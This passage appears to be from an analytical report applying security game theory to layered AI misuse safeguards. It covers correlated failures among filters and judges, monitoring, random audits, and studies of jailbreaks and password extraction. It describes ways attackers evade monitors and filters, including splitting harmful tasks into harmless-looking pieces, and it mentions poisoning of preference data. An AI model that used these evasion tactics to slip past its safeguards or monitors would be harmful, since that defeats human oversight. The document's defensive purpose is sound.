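| Share of requests that are harmful | Private or unknown |
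| Safeguards staff and budget | Private, apart from occasional relative figures |
| Damage from a successful attack | A guess |

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. Without knowing how many people worked on safeguards before, nobody outside the company can calculate what that cost or compare it with the cost of another filter.

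A developer can measure some safeguards' effects less precisely than others. In the invented example, monitoring multiplied the success of split tasks by 0.3. The filter and monitoring would still be the best pair if the true figure were anything up to 0.56, but above that, refusals and account controls would be better. The corresponding limit for the filter's effect on single-session attacks is about 0.47, and tests by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a real upgrade might achieve 0.27. There is no public estimate for monitoring to compare with 0.56, so the most useful experiment in that example would be to have testers split up harmful tasks and count how many they finish with and without monitoring.

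## Whether layers fail independently

Measurements so far mostly describe one safeguard at a time. The route model combines them by multiplying bypass probabilities, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the case for defence in depth is based on the same arithmetic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to defence in depth against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle.

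Layers fail independently if an attack that gets past one is no more or less likely to get past the next. Three layers that each miss half of all attacks would together let through one in eight if they failed independently. If the same attacks get past every layer, half still get through, and two of the three layers add no protection.

### Easy and hard attacks

Engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the teams' programs may still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and many programmers get the hard ones wrong.

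They illustrated this with two coins. Each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60 percent chance under another. If the two sets are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of two tails. The true chance is 26 percent, the average of 16 percent under the first set and 36 percent under the second. The figures differ because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

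For safeguards, let θ be the chance that a layer misses a particular attack. It is high for attacks that are hard to catch and low for easy ones. If two similar layers judge the attack separately, both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all attacks gives

chance that both layers miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the average miss rates of two similar layers gives the squared average but leaves out the variance, which measures how much attacks differ in difficulty. Multiplication therefore understates how often attacks get past both layers, unless every attack is equally hard to catch.

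Suppose each of two layers misses 55 percent of the hardest tenth of attacks and 5 percent of the rest:

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | One layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to catch | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All others | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average | | 10% | 3.25% |

Each layer misses 10 percent of attacks on average, so if the layers failed independently, 1 percent of attacks would pass both. The variance in the miss rate across attacks adds 2.25 percentage points, for a total of 3.25 percent. An attack that has passed one layer has a 32.5 percent chance of passing the other, because more than half of the attacks that pass one layer are hard ones.

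The error grows with the number of layers. Three such layers let through about 1.7 percent of attacks, while multiplication gives 0.1 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent would take eight layers. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for systems in which several versions of a program vote on the output. Under the pattern of difficulty they assumed, a system needed seventeen versions to bring its chance of failure below one in a billion, but a planner who assumed independence would have used only five.

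Experiments confirmed that separately written programs fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes one in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and decisively rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Groups of three that voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs. AI-written programs seem to behave similarly. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from twelve AI models and found that a majority vote among five achieved less than half the gain that independence would have allowed.

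### When attackers choose the hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, but attackers can choose theirs. If they send only the hardest tenth, 30 percent of their attacks pass both layers, about thirty times the rate predicted by multiplying the two layers' failure rates.

Within that tenth, multiplication works again, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. The mistake was to multiply averages taken over a mixture of attacks that no sensible attacker would send. A planner can correct it by splitting the route into one for the hard attacks and one for the rest, and letting the attacker choose between them. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, similarly urged testers of intrusion-detection systems to measure performance by category of attack, and pointed out that attackers control the mixture. This works only if testers know what makes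 some attacks hard to catch, because otherwise they can't separate those attacks from the rest.

Littlewood and Strigini also note that, within any category, two layers together can't miss more attacks than the better layer misses alone, whether or not the layers fail independently.

### Why a weaker layer can be a better partner

The variance formula applies to layers with the same strengths and weaknesses. For layers that differ, Littlewood and colleagues give a more general version, from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

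chance that both miss = (average for layer A) × (average for layer B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. When it is negative, the share of attacks that get past both layers is smaller than the product of their individual miss rates.

The layer in the example, which is weak against one tenth of attacks, could have any of these partners:

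| Second layer | Misses alone | Both miss, ordinary mixture | Both miss, attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak against the same tenth | 10% | 3.25% | 30% |
| Weak against a different tenth | 10% | 0.75% | 2.75% |
| Equally good against everything | 20% | 2% | 11% |

The layer that misses 20 percent of everything is the worst of the three on its own, but it works much better alongside the original layer than a second copy of the original would. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that the two best intrusion detectors are not necessarily the best pair. Ideally, each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

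Designers seldom know enough to arrange this. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the strengths of different methods are usually uncertain, and that a layer very different from the others can still be a bad choice if it is too unreliable.

### Tests on AI systems

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much layers overlap when they review an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer compared the text of each action with 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested the layers on 560 actions that should be blocked.

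Two judges each missed 10.5 percent of these actions, and 5.2 percent got past both. If the judges had failed independently, only 1.1 percent would have. The rules missed 13.4 percent, more than either judge, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if they failed independently. Using judges from different companies helped little.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. By this measure, the two similar layers in the invented example count as about 1.5 independent layers. Yang's pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6, and the rules plus a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

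Improving one layer did not always improve the whole system. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer actions, but none of the extra actions it caught were ones that any group of three judges had missed. It also wasn't enough for the rule layer to differ from the judges. It missed 53 percent of cases from areas that the standard rules didn't cover, so there it could stop only about half of what a judge let through. Nobody in these tests adapted to the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

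In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around two older open-weight models and used adaptive attacks to try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. On the main model, a single classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the success rate of one type of attack from 74 percent to 3 percent. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. The classifier still let through 19 percent of a second type of attack, so its effectiveness depended on the attacker's method.

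Among pairs without that classifier, safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. Differences in how easily the unprotected model answered each request accounted for about 70 percent of this association, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. But the results of two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model matched about as closely as those of any pair of safeguards. The experiment therefore shows that some requests are easier to get answered whichever safeguard is in place, but not that the safeguards share a flaw.

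Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared estimates from single layers with results for the assembled system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimates understated how many attacks got through. They also understated how often the system would refuse harmless test requests. The estimated rate was 60 percent, and the actual rate was 83 percent. One possible reason is that some layers alter the prompt that later layers receive.

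### The password game

The password game run by Pfister and colleagues gives more encouraging evidence. In late 2024, more than 15,000 people played a version that randomly assigned them one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks for the chatbot. They faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages or answers that contained certain words, another used a language model to judge the exchange, and the third gave the chatbot long, detailed instructions to protect the password. Players who beat all three moved on to a level that combined them.

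Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9 to 6.4 percent of players who reached the level that combined the defences beat it, depending on the task. Everyone who reached that level had already beaten each defence separately. A separate table, which counts sessions rather than players, implies higher success rates, so the exact figure is uncertain.

To see which defences caught which attacks, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session on two of the tasks and submitted it to all three defences. They left out prompts that a simple instruction to the chatbot could stop. Only 14.5 percent of the remaining prompts were blocked by all three defences, and each defence caught some attacks that both of the others missed. The group concludes that combining defences can increase security.

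The 14.5 percent shows that the defences were not copies of one another, but not that they were independent. Three independent defences that each blocked 52.5 percent of attacks would produce the same figure, and so could many combinations of dependent ones. The choice of prompts also made it less likely that all three defences would block the same prompt, because many of the prompts had just beaten one of them. For a planner, the important number is the share of attacks that no defence blocks.

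The language-model judge was unexpectedly weak. Pfister and colleagues attribute this partly to using the same model for the judge and the chatbot, which made both vulnerable to the same attacks. A defence that used different information, the number of messages already flagged in the session, did better. They replayed successful sessions whose final prompt had got past every defence and found that ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75 percent of them. This rule worked because players usually made clumsier attempts first, but a real attacker could practise elsewhere or open a new account.

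Combining defences also combines their false positives. With the two more capable models, the combined defence blocked about 2 percent of ordinary requests, but 26 to 32 percent of harmless requests that the group wrote to look suspicious.

### Buying difference and testing the whole

A planner should spend money on layers that use different information or work in different ways. A second filter trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss many of the same attacks. Account controls and monitoring use information beyond the single request, so a disguise that gets past a filter doesn't automatically get past them.

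Plans that spread protection over several routes are also less sensitive to whether layers fail independently. In the invented safeguard example, suppose the upgrades overlapped completely, so that only the most effective one counted on each route. The filter and monitoring would still have a worst case of 0.12, because they mainly protect different routes. The worst case for refusals and account controls would rise from 0.168 to 0.21. Adding account controls to the filter and monitoring would reduce the worst case only to 0.10, instead of 0.063. By running the calculation under both assumptions, a planner can identify upgrades that are worth buying only if the layers fail independently.

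The budget should also cover testing of the complete system. Testers can start by sending the same attacks to every layer and recording each verdict, even after one layer has blocked the attack. This shows how often layers miss the same attack, which separate tests can't. Skilled attackers then need to try to break the assembled system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that a pipeline stopped every standard attack on one dataset, but an attack they designed for layered defences succeeded 71 percent of the time.

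Testing every possible plan would take too much work. In the invented example, the planner needs 15 estimates if they multiply, but 48 if testers measure every plan on all three routes, and each further upgrade doubles the number of plans. The planner can instead use multiplication to find a few promising plans, have testers attack each one as a whole, replace the calculated probabilities with the measured ones, and solve the game again. If 300 separate attempts on one route all fail, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar attempts would succeed. That confidence doesn't extend to kinds of attack they haven't tried.

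## What the attacker knows, wants and can spend

The three-stage game assumes that the attacker sees the defences, wants to do as much damage as possible, and has resources with a known limit. Brown and colleagues defend such assumptions as cautious. Civilian planners, unlike military planners, have little experience of judging what an enemy will probably do, so Brown and colleagues tell them to plan for what is possible rather than what seems likely. However, money spent defending against an attack that nobody would attempt can't be used to stop the attacks that people do attempt.

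### Defences in plain sight

Attackers can test a chatbot's filters and refusals directly, so it is sensible to assume they know about these safeguards. Monitoring is harder to observe, because attackers rarely find out which conversations a reviewer read or what led to a ban.

The border study near Yuma illustrates how much secrecy can help a defender. With no improvements, the infiltrator's best route passed through downtown Yuma and left the city to the northeast. Brown and colleagues added a checkpoint, a remote observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road, all of them visible, and then a second checkpoint. These additions raised the chance of detection only from 4 percent to 11 percent. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, placed to catch someone on the downtown route, raised it to 60 percent.

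The infiltrator could plan around the visible defences, so they achieved little. The hidden ones worked because the infiltrator chose a route as if they weren't there, while the planner scored that route with them in place. The 60 percent therefore measures the benefit of surprise, which lasts only until infiltrators catch on. After that, planners have to rely on unpredictability instead.

Stackelberg security games combine unpredictability with an attacker who watches. The defender commits to probabilities instead of a fixed plan. The attacker can learn the probabilities, for example by observing patrols for a month, but can't know where the guards will be on a particular day. If π(w) is the probability of using plan w, the defender's problem becomes

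min over π, max over x, of the sum over all plans w of π(w) × f(w, x)

Suppose a developer has two queues of suspicious conversations, one about biology and one about cybersecurity, and a single review team that can read only one queue a day. A missed attack costs $10 million in biology and $5 million in cybersecurity. If attackers can predict which queue the team will read, the team's best option is to always read the biology queue, and the developer loses $5 million to a cybersecurity attack. If the team instead reads the biology queue on a random two-thirds of days, an attack in either area costs about $3.3 million on average. This works even if attackers know the two-thirds figure, as long as the developer keeps each day's choice secret.

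Kim and colleagues want to use these games in AI oversight. They describe a version that also drops the assumption that the attacker's and defender's aims are exactly opposed. Each target has one payoff for the defender and one for the attacker if it is guarded, and another pair if it isn't. US air marshals and the Coast Guard have used such games to schedule patrols.

The clearest use of randomness in Kim and colleagues' proposal is in checking training data. Developers often pay large numbers of people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on their preferences. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 percent of these comparisons can meaningfully change the model's behaviour. If auditors always recheck the same kinds of data, a dishonest worker can corrupt other kinds instead. Under the proposal, auditors would choose data at random, with higher odds for the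 data that could do the most harm.

Kim and colleagues admit that no attacker would know the whole audit policy. They argue that attackers can often learn parts of it, such as whose work gets rechecked, and that a policy that still works after a partial leak should also do well when attackers learn less. They leave open how to design random audits that attackers can partly observe, and what a defender could gain by assuming a weaker attacker.

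A developer can't randomize every safeguard. Refusal training, for example, is done months in advance and leaves little to randomize afterward. Randomness also helps only if the attacker loses something when an attempt fails. Suppose a filter checked a random half of requests and blocked the harmful ones it found without penalizing the sender. An attacker who kept resending the same request would get it through within five tries about 97 percent of the time. If detection led to a ban, the attacker would have one try per account.

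Random checks are more useful against long campaigns. If reviewers read a random tenth of conversations on a sensitive subject, an attacker who needs 20 such conversations has a 12 percent chance of none of them being reviewed. The reviewers still have to recognise the misuse, which is difficult if the attacker has split the task into harmless-looking pieces.

*Optimal Blends of History and Intelligence* (Latek, 2011) describes models by Powell in which a government hides or reveals information to steer terrorists towards or away from particular targets. Under some conditions the government gains from openness, because its security agencies can analyse threats and coordinate better when they share information. A developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to tell other developers about a jailbreak it hasn't fully fixed.

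### Attackers who want something else, or choose badly

Planning for an attacker who wants maximum damage gives an upper limit on the harm from the listed attacks, but many misusers have other goals, such as criminals who want money and spies who want information. Even a terrorist group may not use smallpox, because it can't get the virus or because the epidemic might reach its own community.

Suppose a developer can block only one of two attacks. Sabotage does $20 million of damage and earns the attacker nothing, while extortion does $10 million of damage and pays well. A plan that minimizes the worst-case loss blocks sabotage. It leaves a loss of $10 million, because the attacker would then choose extortion whether they wanted money or destruction. Blocking extortion instead leaves no loss if the attacker only wants money, but a loss of $20 million if they want destruction. The worst-case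 plan therefore has the lower expected loss only if the attacker is more likely than not to be destructive.

A planner using this reasoning must estimate that chance, but attackers don't publish their aims. Alderson and colleagues preferred to assume the worst case for infrastructure for this reason. A developer may be in a better position because it can read the conversations of the attackers it catches. Their requests often make their aims obvious, although attackers who escape detection may want different things.

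Attackers also make mistakes, and a method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema may be a fair description of those who do. It makes the probability of each attack proportional to how good that attack looks to the attacker. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua rightly object that an attacker who calculated correctly would always choose the best attack.

Models of imperfect rationality often include a number for how reliably people pick the better option. In one such model, called quantal response, better options are more likely but never certain. Applied to the safeguard example, it can take the form

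chance of choosing route x = p(x)^k / the sum of p^k over all routes

where p is the chance of success on a route under the developer's plan. If k is 0, attackers choose at random. If k is 1, they choose in proportion to the chance of success, and if k is very large, they nearly always take the easiest route. The average chance of success in the invented example is then:

| How attackers choose | After adding account controls | After adding refusals | After adding the filter and monitoring |
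|---|---|---|---|
| At random (k = 0) | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.100 |
| In proportion to success (k = 1) | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.102 |
| Always the easiest route | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0.120 |

Account controls are the best single safeguard to buy only if attackers hardly notice which routes are easier. Refusals are better once k reaches about 0.5. A developer that buys refusals when attackers choose at random loses about 2 percentage points, while one that buys account controls when attackers always find the easiest route loses 4. With two units to spend, the filter and monitoring are the best pair in all three cases. In this example, a planner who can't measure k loses little by assuming that attackers choose well. The assumption would matter more for deciding how much to spend in total, because it overstates the harm that careless attackers do.

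### How much the attacker can spend

Unless the model limits the attacker's resources, the worst attack would usually be to strike everything at once. Brown and colleagues suggest setting the limit high enough that nobody expects a real group to exceed it. For example, they doubt that terrorists could hit more than ten electrical substations in one region simultaneously, so ten would be a cautious choice. A planner who is less sure can solve the model for a range of limits and see how the answer changes.

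They did this for the US oil reserve in Louisiana, letting the attacker destroy no components, then one, then two, and so on. With no defences, destroying the two storage sites was enough to stop all output. If planners protected a "critical backbone" of components connecting those sites to many parts of the distribution network, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components before output fell below half. The guarded zones described earlier worked against any number of strikes, so a planner who could afford them and accept losing a quarter of capacity wouldn't need to know the attacker's limit.

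The safeguard example can be solved in the same way, with attackers who have progressively more resources:

| Routes the attacker can use | Best single upgrade | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| One session only | Filter (0.10) | Filter and refusals (0.05) |
| One session or a split task | Refusals (0.24) | Filter and monitoring (0.09) |
| One session, a split task or a verified account | Refusals (0.24) | Filter and monitoring (0.12) |

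The numbers in brackets are the worst-case chances of success. A developer with one or two units to spend can choose the best plan without knowing whether the attacker can get a verified account. It does need to know whether the attacker can split a task, because that changes both the best single upgrade and the best pair.

A fixed limit also leaves out that attackers decide how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat the attacker's effort as a continuous quantity that the attacker chooses. A simple invented case shows why this matters. Let e be the attacker's effort and d the developer's spending on defence, both in thousands of dollars. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability e / (e + d) and success is worth $100,000 to the attacker. The attacker's most profitable effort is then

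e = √(100d) − d

as long as d is below 100. When the developer spends $4,000, the attacker spends $16,000 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. When the developer spends $25,000, the attacker also raises its spending to $25,000, and the success rate falls to 50 percent. A planner who had assumed that the attacker would go on spending $16,000 would have expected 39 percent. But when the developer spends $64,000, attacking becomes less attractive, and the attacker goes back to $16,000 and succeeds only 20 percent of the time. At $100,000 the attacker gives up.

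In this example, a planner who assumes that attackers' effort is fixed overestimates the benefit of strengthening a weak defence and underestimates the benefit of strengthening a good one. A developer could look for signs that effort responds to safeguards by checking whether attackers spend longer on each attempt after a safeguard is improved.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Many risk analysts would rather estimate how likely each attack is than assume the worst case. That estimate is the threat term in the threat, vulnerability and consequence scores described earlier.

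The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006 and asked a committee of scientists to review it. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, report that the committee faulted the assessment for needless complexity and for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The committee's report, published by the National Academies, recommended modelling them that way. It also discussed exercises in which a "red team" plays the terrorists and tries to win, which can reveal how defenders would respond to each kind of attack.

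In 2010, Barry Ezell and co-authors defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that expected loss is a useful first indicator of that risk, and that estimating the probability of an attack from current knowledge is not fundamentally different from doing so for a natural disaster or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject that comparison because an earthquake doesn't react to estimates of earthquake risk.

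Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The third attack then becomes the most likely, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it. An uncertain attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right even if the experts had drawn it up at random.

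Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may later learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. A defender who prepares only for B, because it is more likely to succeed, has a 40 percent chance of facing A instead if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work.

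Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will each work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that an attacker who finds both attacks will work chooses A. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the attack probabilities the defender can't rule out. Here that plan is the light defence against both attacks.

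They also describe the last row as the lowest-risk case because an attacker who learns that neither attack will work does nothing, which happens 28 percent of the time. But the chance of a successful attack is 72 percent in that row, compared with 60 percent when the attacker can't find out anything useful. Better information leads to fewer attacks in this example, but the remaining attacks all succeed. A developer's situation is often close to the last row, since misusers can test many methods on the chatbot before relying on them.

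Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent a record that mixes two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. But the elite attackers have mostly used type A, so a defender who sees only the totals would conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens its protection against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. A developer's logs could be misleading in the same way if skilled attackers favour one method and casual misusers another. Recording each attacker's apparent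 skill would reduce the problem, although skill is hard to judge from a conversation.

These examples are strong evidence against treating attack probabilities as fixed facts, but they don't show that the probabilities are useless. Brown and Cox themselves note that if the attacker's research would change the chances only slightly, the simple prediction is correct and the defender should concentrate on B.

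Rios and Rios Insua try to derive the probability of each attack instead of asking experts for it directly. In their method, adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs as a range of possibilities, then works out the attacker's best choice for each one. An attack's estimated probability is the share of cases in which it is the best choice. They object to ordinary game theory mainly because it usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when each side is trying to hide them.

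Their example is a government that must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the threat comes from attackers who can analyse its decision and a 20 percent chance that it comes from a group whose reasoning it knows less about. On a scale where 100 is best, the government values a flight without a successful hijacking at 80 with marshals, because they are expensive, and at 100 without them. A successful hijacking scores 0 with marshals and 10 without. An attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time with marshals and 80 percent without. If q is the probability of an attempt, the expected scores are

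with marshals: 80 − 8q

without marshals: 100 − 72q

Marshals are therefore worthwhile if q is above about 31 percent. The government needs only enough evidence to judge whether q is above or below that threshold, not its exact value. A worst-case planner would assume an attempt and always choose marshals.

This method can lead to an endless regress, because to predict the attacker, the defender has to consider what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, use a deliberately uninformative guess for the rest, and test how much the answer depends on that guess. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of games.

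Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, of the US Military Academy at West Point, proposed a compromise in January 2010. According to Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), they keep probabilities for attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of an attack, but treat the choice of attack as a decision. Their bioterrorism model has the same three stages as the power-grid game, including a budget for the first, but chance also affects whether the attacker can carry out the attack, whether anyone detects it, and how much harm it does. In simplified form, the model is

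min over w in W, max over x in X, of the expected value of (min over y of the damage)

Here w might include a larger stock of vaccine, x the choice of a disease and a target, and y the decision to release the vaccine.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley demonstrated the model with illustrative numbers, so its results concern the method rather than the actual threat from any disease. They found that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change how risks rank and may underestimate them. In the safeguard example, averaging over the three routes does both. It puts the attacker's chance of success with no upgrades at 0.30 instead of 0.40, and it makes account controls look like a better first upgrade than refusals.

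The dispute continued after the compromise, with Ezell and Collins (2010) replying in the same journal a few months later in *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley, Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, then compared the assumptions and results of event trees, decision trees, game theory and combinations of them by applying them all to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material.

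The compromise is the most practical of these positions for AI safeguards. Testers can estimate how often a given attack gets past a filter, and publishing the estimate doesn't change how the filter behaves, though the attacker might well change route in response. A developer can therefore use probabilities for the safeguards and let the model determine the attacker's route, as the safeguard example does.

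### Skilled groups and casual misusers

The assumptions of the three-stage game fit a skilled group best. The espionage group that misused Claude split its task into harmless-looking requests and invented a cover story, so it clearly thought about how to get around the safeguards. A planner should assume that such a group will find the easiest route. Its aims may be narrower than maximum damage, and its budget is hard to estimate, so the planner should test several possible aims and budgets. How often attackers used each method in the past is a poor guide, because there are few cases and each group can change its method.

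Casual misusers don't study the safeguards as a whole, and they have little time or money to spend. Many of them will try a request, perhaps add a trick they found online, and stop if it doesn't work. Because there are many of them, a developer can estimate from its traffic how often they try each method, and an average is a reasonable measure of the harm they do. But the estimate can quickly go out of date if a skilled attacker publishes a method that anyone can copy.

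A developer has to protect against both groups with one budget. In the safeguard example, suppose casual misusers only ever ask for everything in one session, while a skilled group takes the easiest of the three routes. Let h be the damage that casual misusers would do if all their attempts succeeded, divided by the same figure for the skilled group. With one unit to spend, the total expected damage, measured in units of the skilled group's figure, is

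with the filter: 0.10h + 0.30

with refusals: 0.20h + 0.24

The filter is the better choice if h is above 0.6. It doesn't stop split tasks, but it stops most of the people who would never think of splitting one. With two units, the filter and monitoring are still the best pair unless casual misusers could do more than three times as much damage as the skilled group. If someone published an easy recipe for splitting tasks, casual misusers could split them too, and refusals would again be the best first choice.

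## Attackers who learn and developers who repair

The classic game is played once, over a list of attacks the planner wrote beforehand. But misusers come back after a patch or a ban, sometimes with methods that aren't on the list.

### One more move

In the invented safeguard example, the developer could answer the attacker's choice of route with either a patch or an account sweep. Suppose the attacker can pick a new route after that. The formula gains another "max" at the end, and the response becomes one more commitment that the attacker can plan around. The worst-case chances of success for three of the plans are then:

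| Plan | Game ends with the response | Attacker can switch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.072 | 0.108 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Monitoring and account controls | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Refusals and monitoring were the best pair when the developer could rely on patching the single-session route. Now the attacker can wait for the patch and then move to a verified account, so the best pair is again the filter and monitoring, as it was when the developer could not respond.

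With many rounds, timing matters too. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study an intruder who moves step by step through a network towards a critical machine. The defender checks a few points at random times, and the intruder advances in between. If the intruder takes steps at rate λ and the defender returns at rate λ_D, the chance of completing at least n steps before the next check is

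(λ / (λ + λ_D))^n

In this model, an intruder who moves as fast as the defender completes five steps between two checks about 3 percent of the time, and one who moves four times as fast does so 33 percent of the time. Reviewers who occasionally check on a long misuse campaign are in a similar race. But the model's defender gets no alerts between checks and so never learns where the intruder is, whereas a developer can learn a good deal from each campaign it catches.

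### Three conditions for closing every gap

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when a developer that keeps finding and fixing failures will eventually have none left. They start with a finite set of N attacks and three conditions. Discovery must be persistent, meaning that in every round testers have at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. Repair must be effective, so that a reported attack no longer works in the next round. The developer must also retain its repairs, so that later updates never undo them.

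Under these conditions, a given attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any attack survives is therefore at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero. The developer finishes with probability 1, and the expected number of rounds is at most

N / ε

With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1 percent, the bound is 100,000 rounds. This is very loose, and the same proof gives a 95 percent chance of finishing within 991 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks would add only about 70 rounds to the 991, but halving ε would double the total. A few attacks that testers hardly ever find can therefore delay the developer more than a large number that are easy to find.

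Each condition can fail. Persistent discovery fails if testing declines too quickly. If the chance of finding a particular attack is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody ever finds it. If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, somebody will eventually find it.

Retention is hard for AI developers because they keep retraining and replacing their models, and further training can weaken earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of recorded attacks that every update must block, along with harmless requests it must allow. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a program that checks proofs. An update that passes such a test still blocks the recorded attacks, but it may not block variations on them.

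Effective repair may be the weakest of the three. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a contest over software flaws in which the AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds where the AI defender changed the code. Imperfect repair doesn't invalidate the theorem, because the developer can try again. If each repair works with probability q, the effective discovery rate falls from ε to εq, provided that failed repairs do no damage. But if q were 2 in 117, the bound on the waiting time would be almost 60 times as long. That estimate is too pessimistic for a chatbot, because the attacker in this contest could read the patches, while a misuser can't read a developer's classifier. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, so they weren't independent trials.

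Failed repairs can also go unnoticed. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete security fixes in Linux were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but a spelling error in one fix lasted 1,564 days. According to *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), the expected number of follow-up fixes in Linux grows with the size of the original fix raised to the power 0.7, so a fix ten times as large can be expected to need about five times as many.

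### When new attacks keep arriving

The set of possible attacks also grows, because a model that accepts longer conversations or uses new tools can be attacked in new ways. Majumdar and Chavan prove that under similar conditions each attack is still covered eventually. But there may never be a time when all of them are covered.

A queue shows how both statements can be true. Suppose two new attacks appear every day and the developer repairs one a day, in order of arrival. The developer eventually repairs every attack, though one that appears on day 100 has to wait until around day 200. Meanwhile, the number of open attacks grows to 100 after 100 days and 365 after a year, and an attacker needs only one of them.

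The developer can catch up if one repair covers many related attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers try one at random in each round. If every repair covers a single attack, repairing them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study what happens without such families. Their attacker hides a harmful aim by combining several "skills", here meaning ways of disguising a request. The defender has a limited budget to divide among the combinations, and the attacker chooses the least protected one. In the simplest case, with a single harmful aim and no protection carrying over from one combination to another, the attacker succeeds with probability

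1 − b / n

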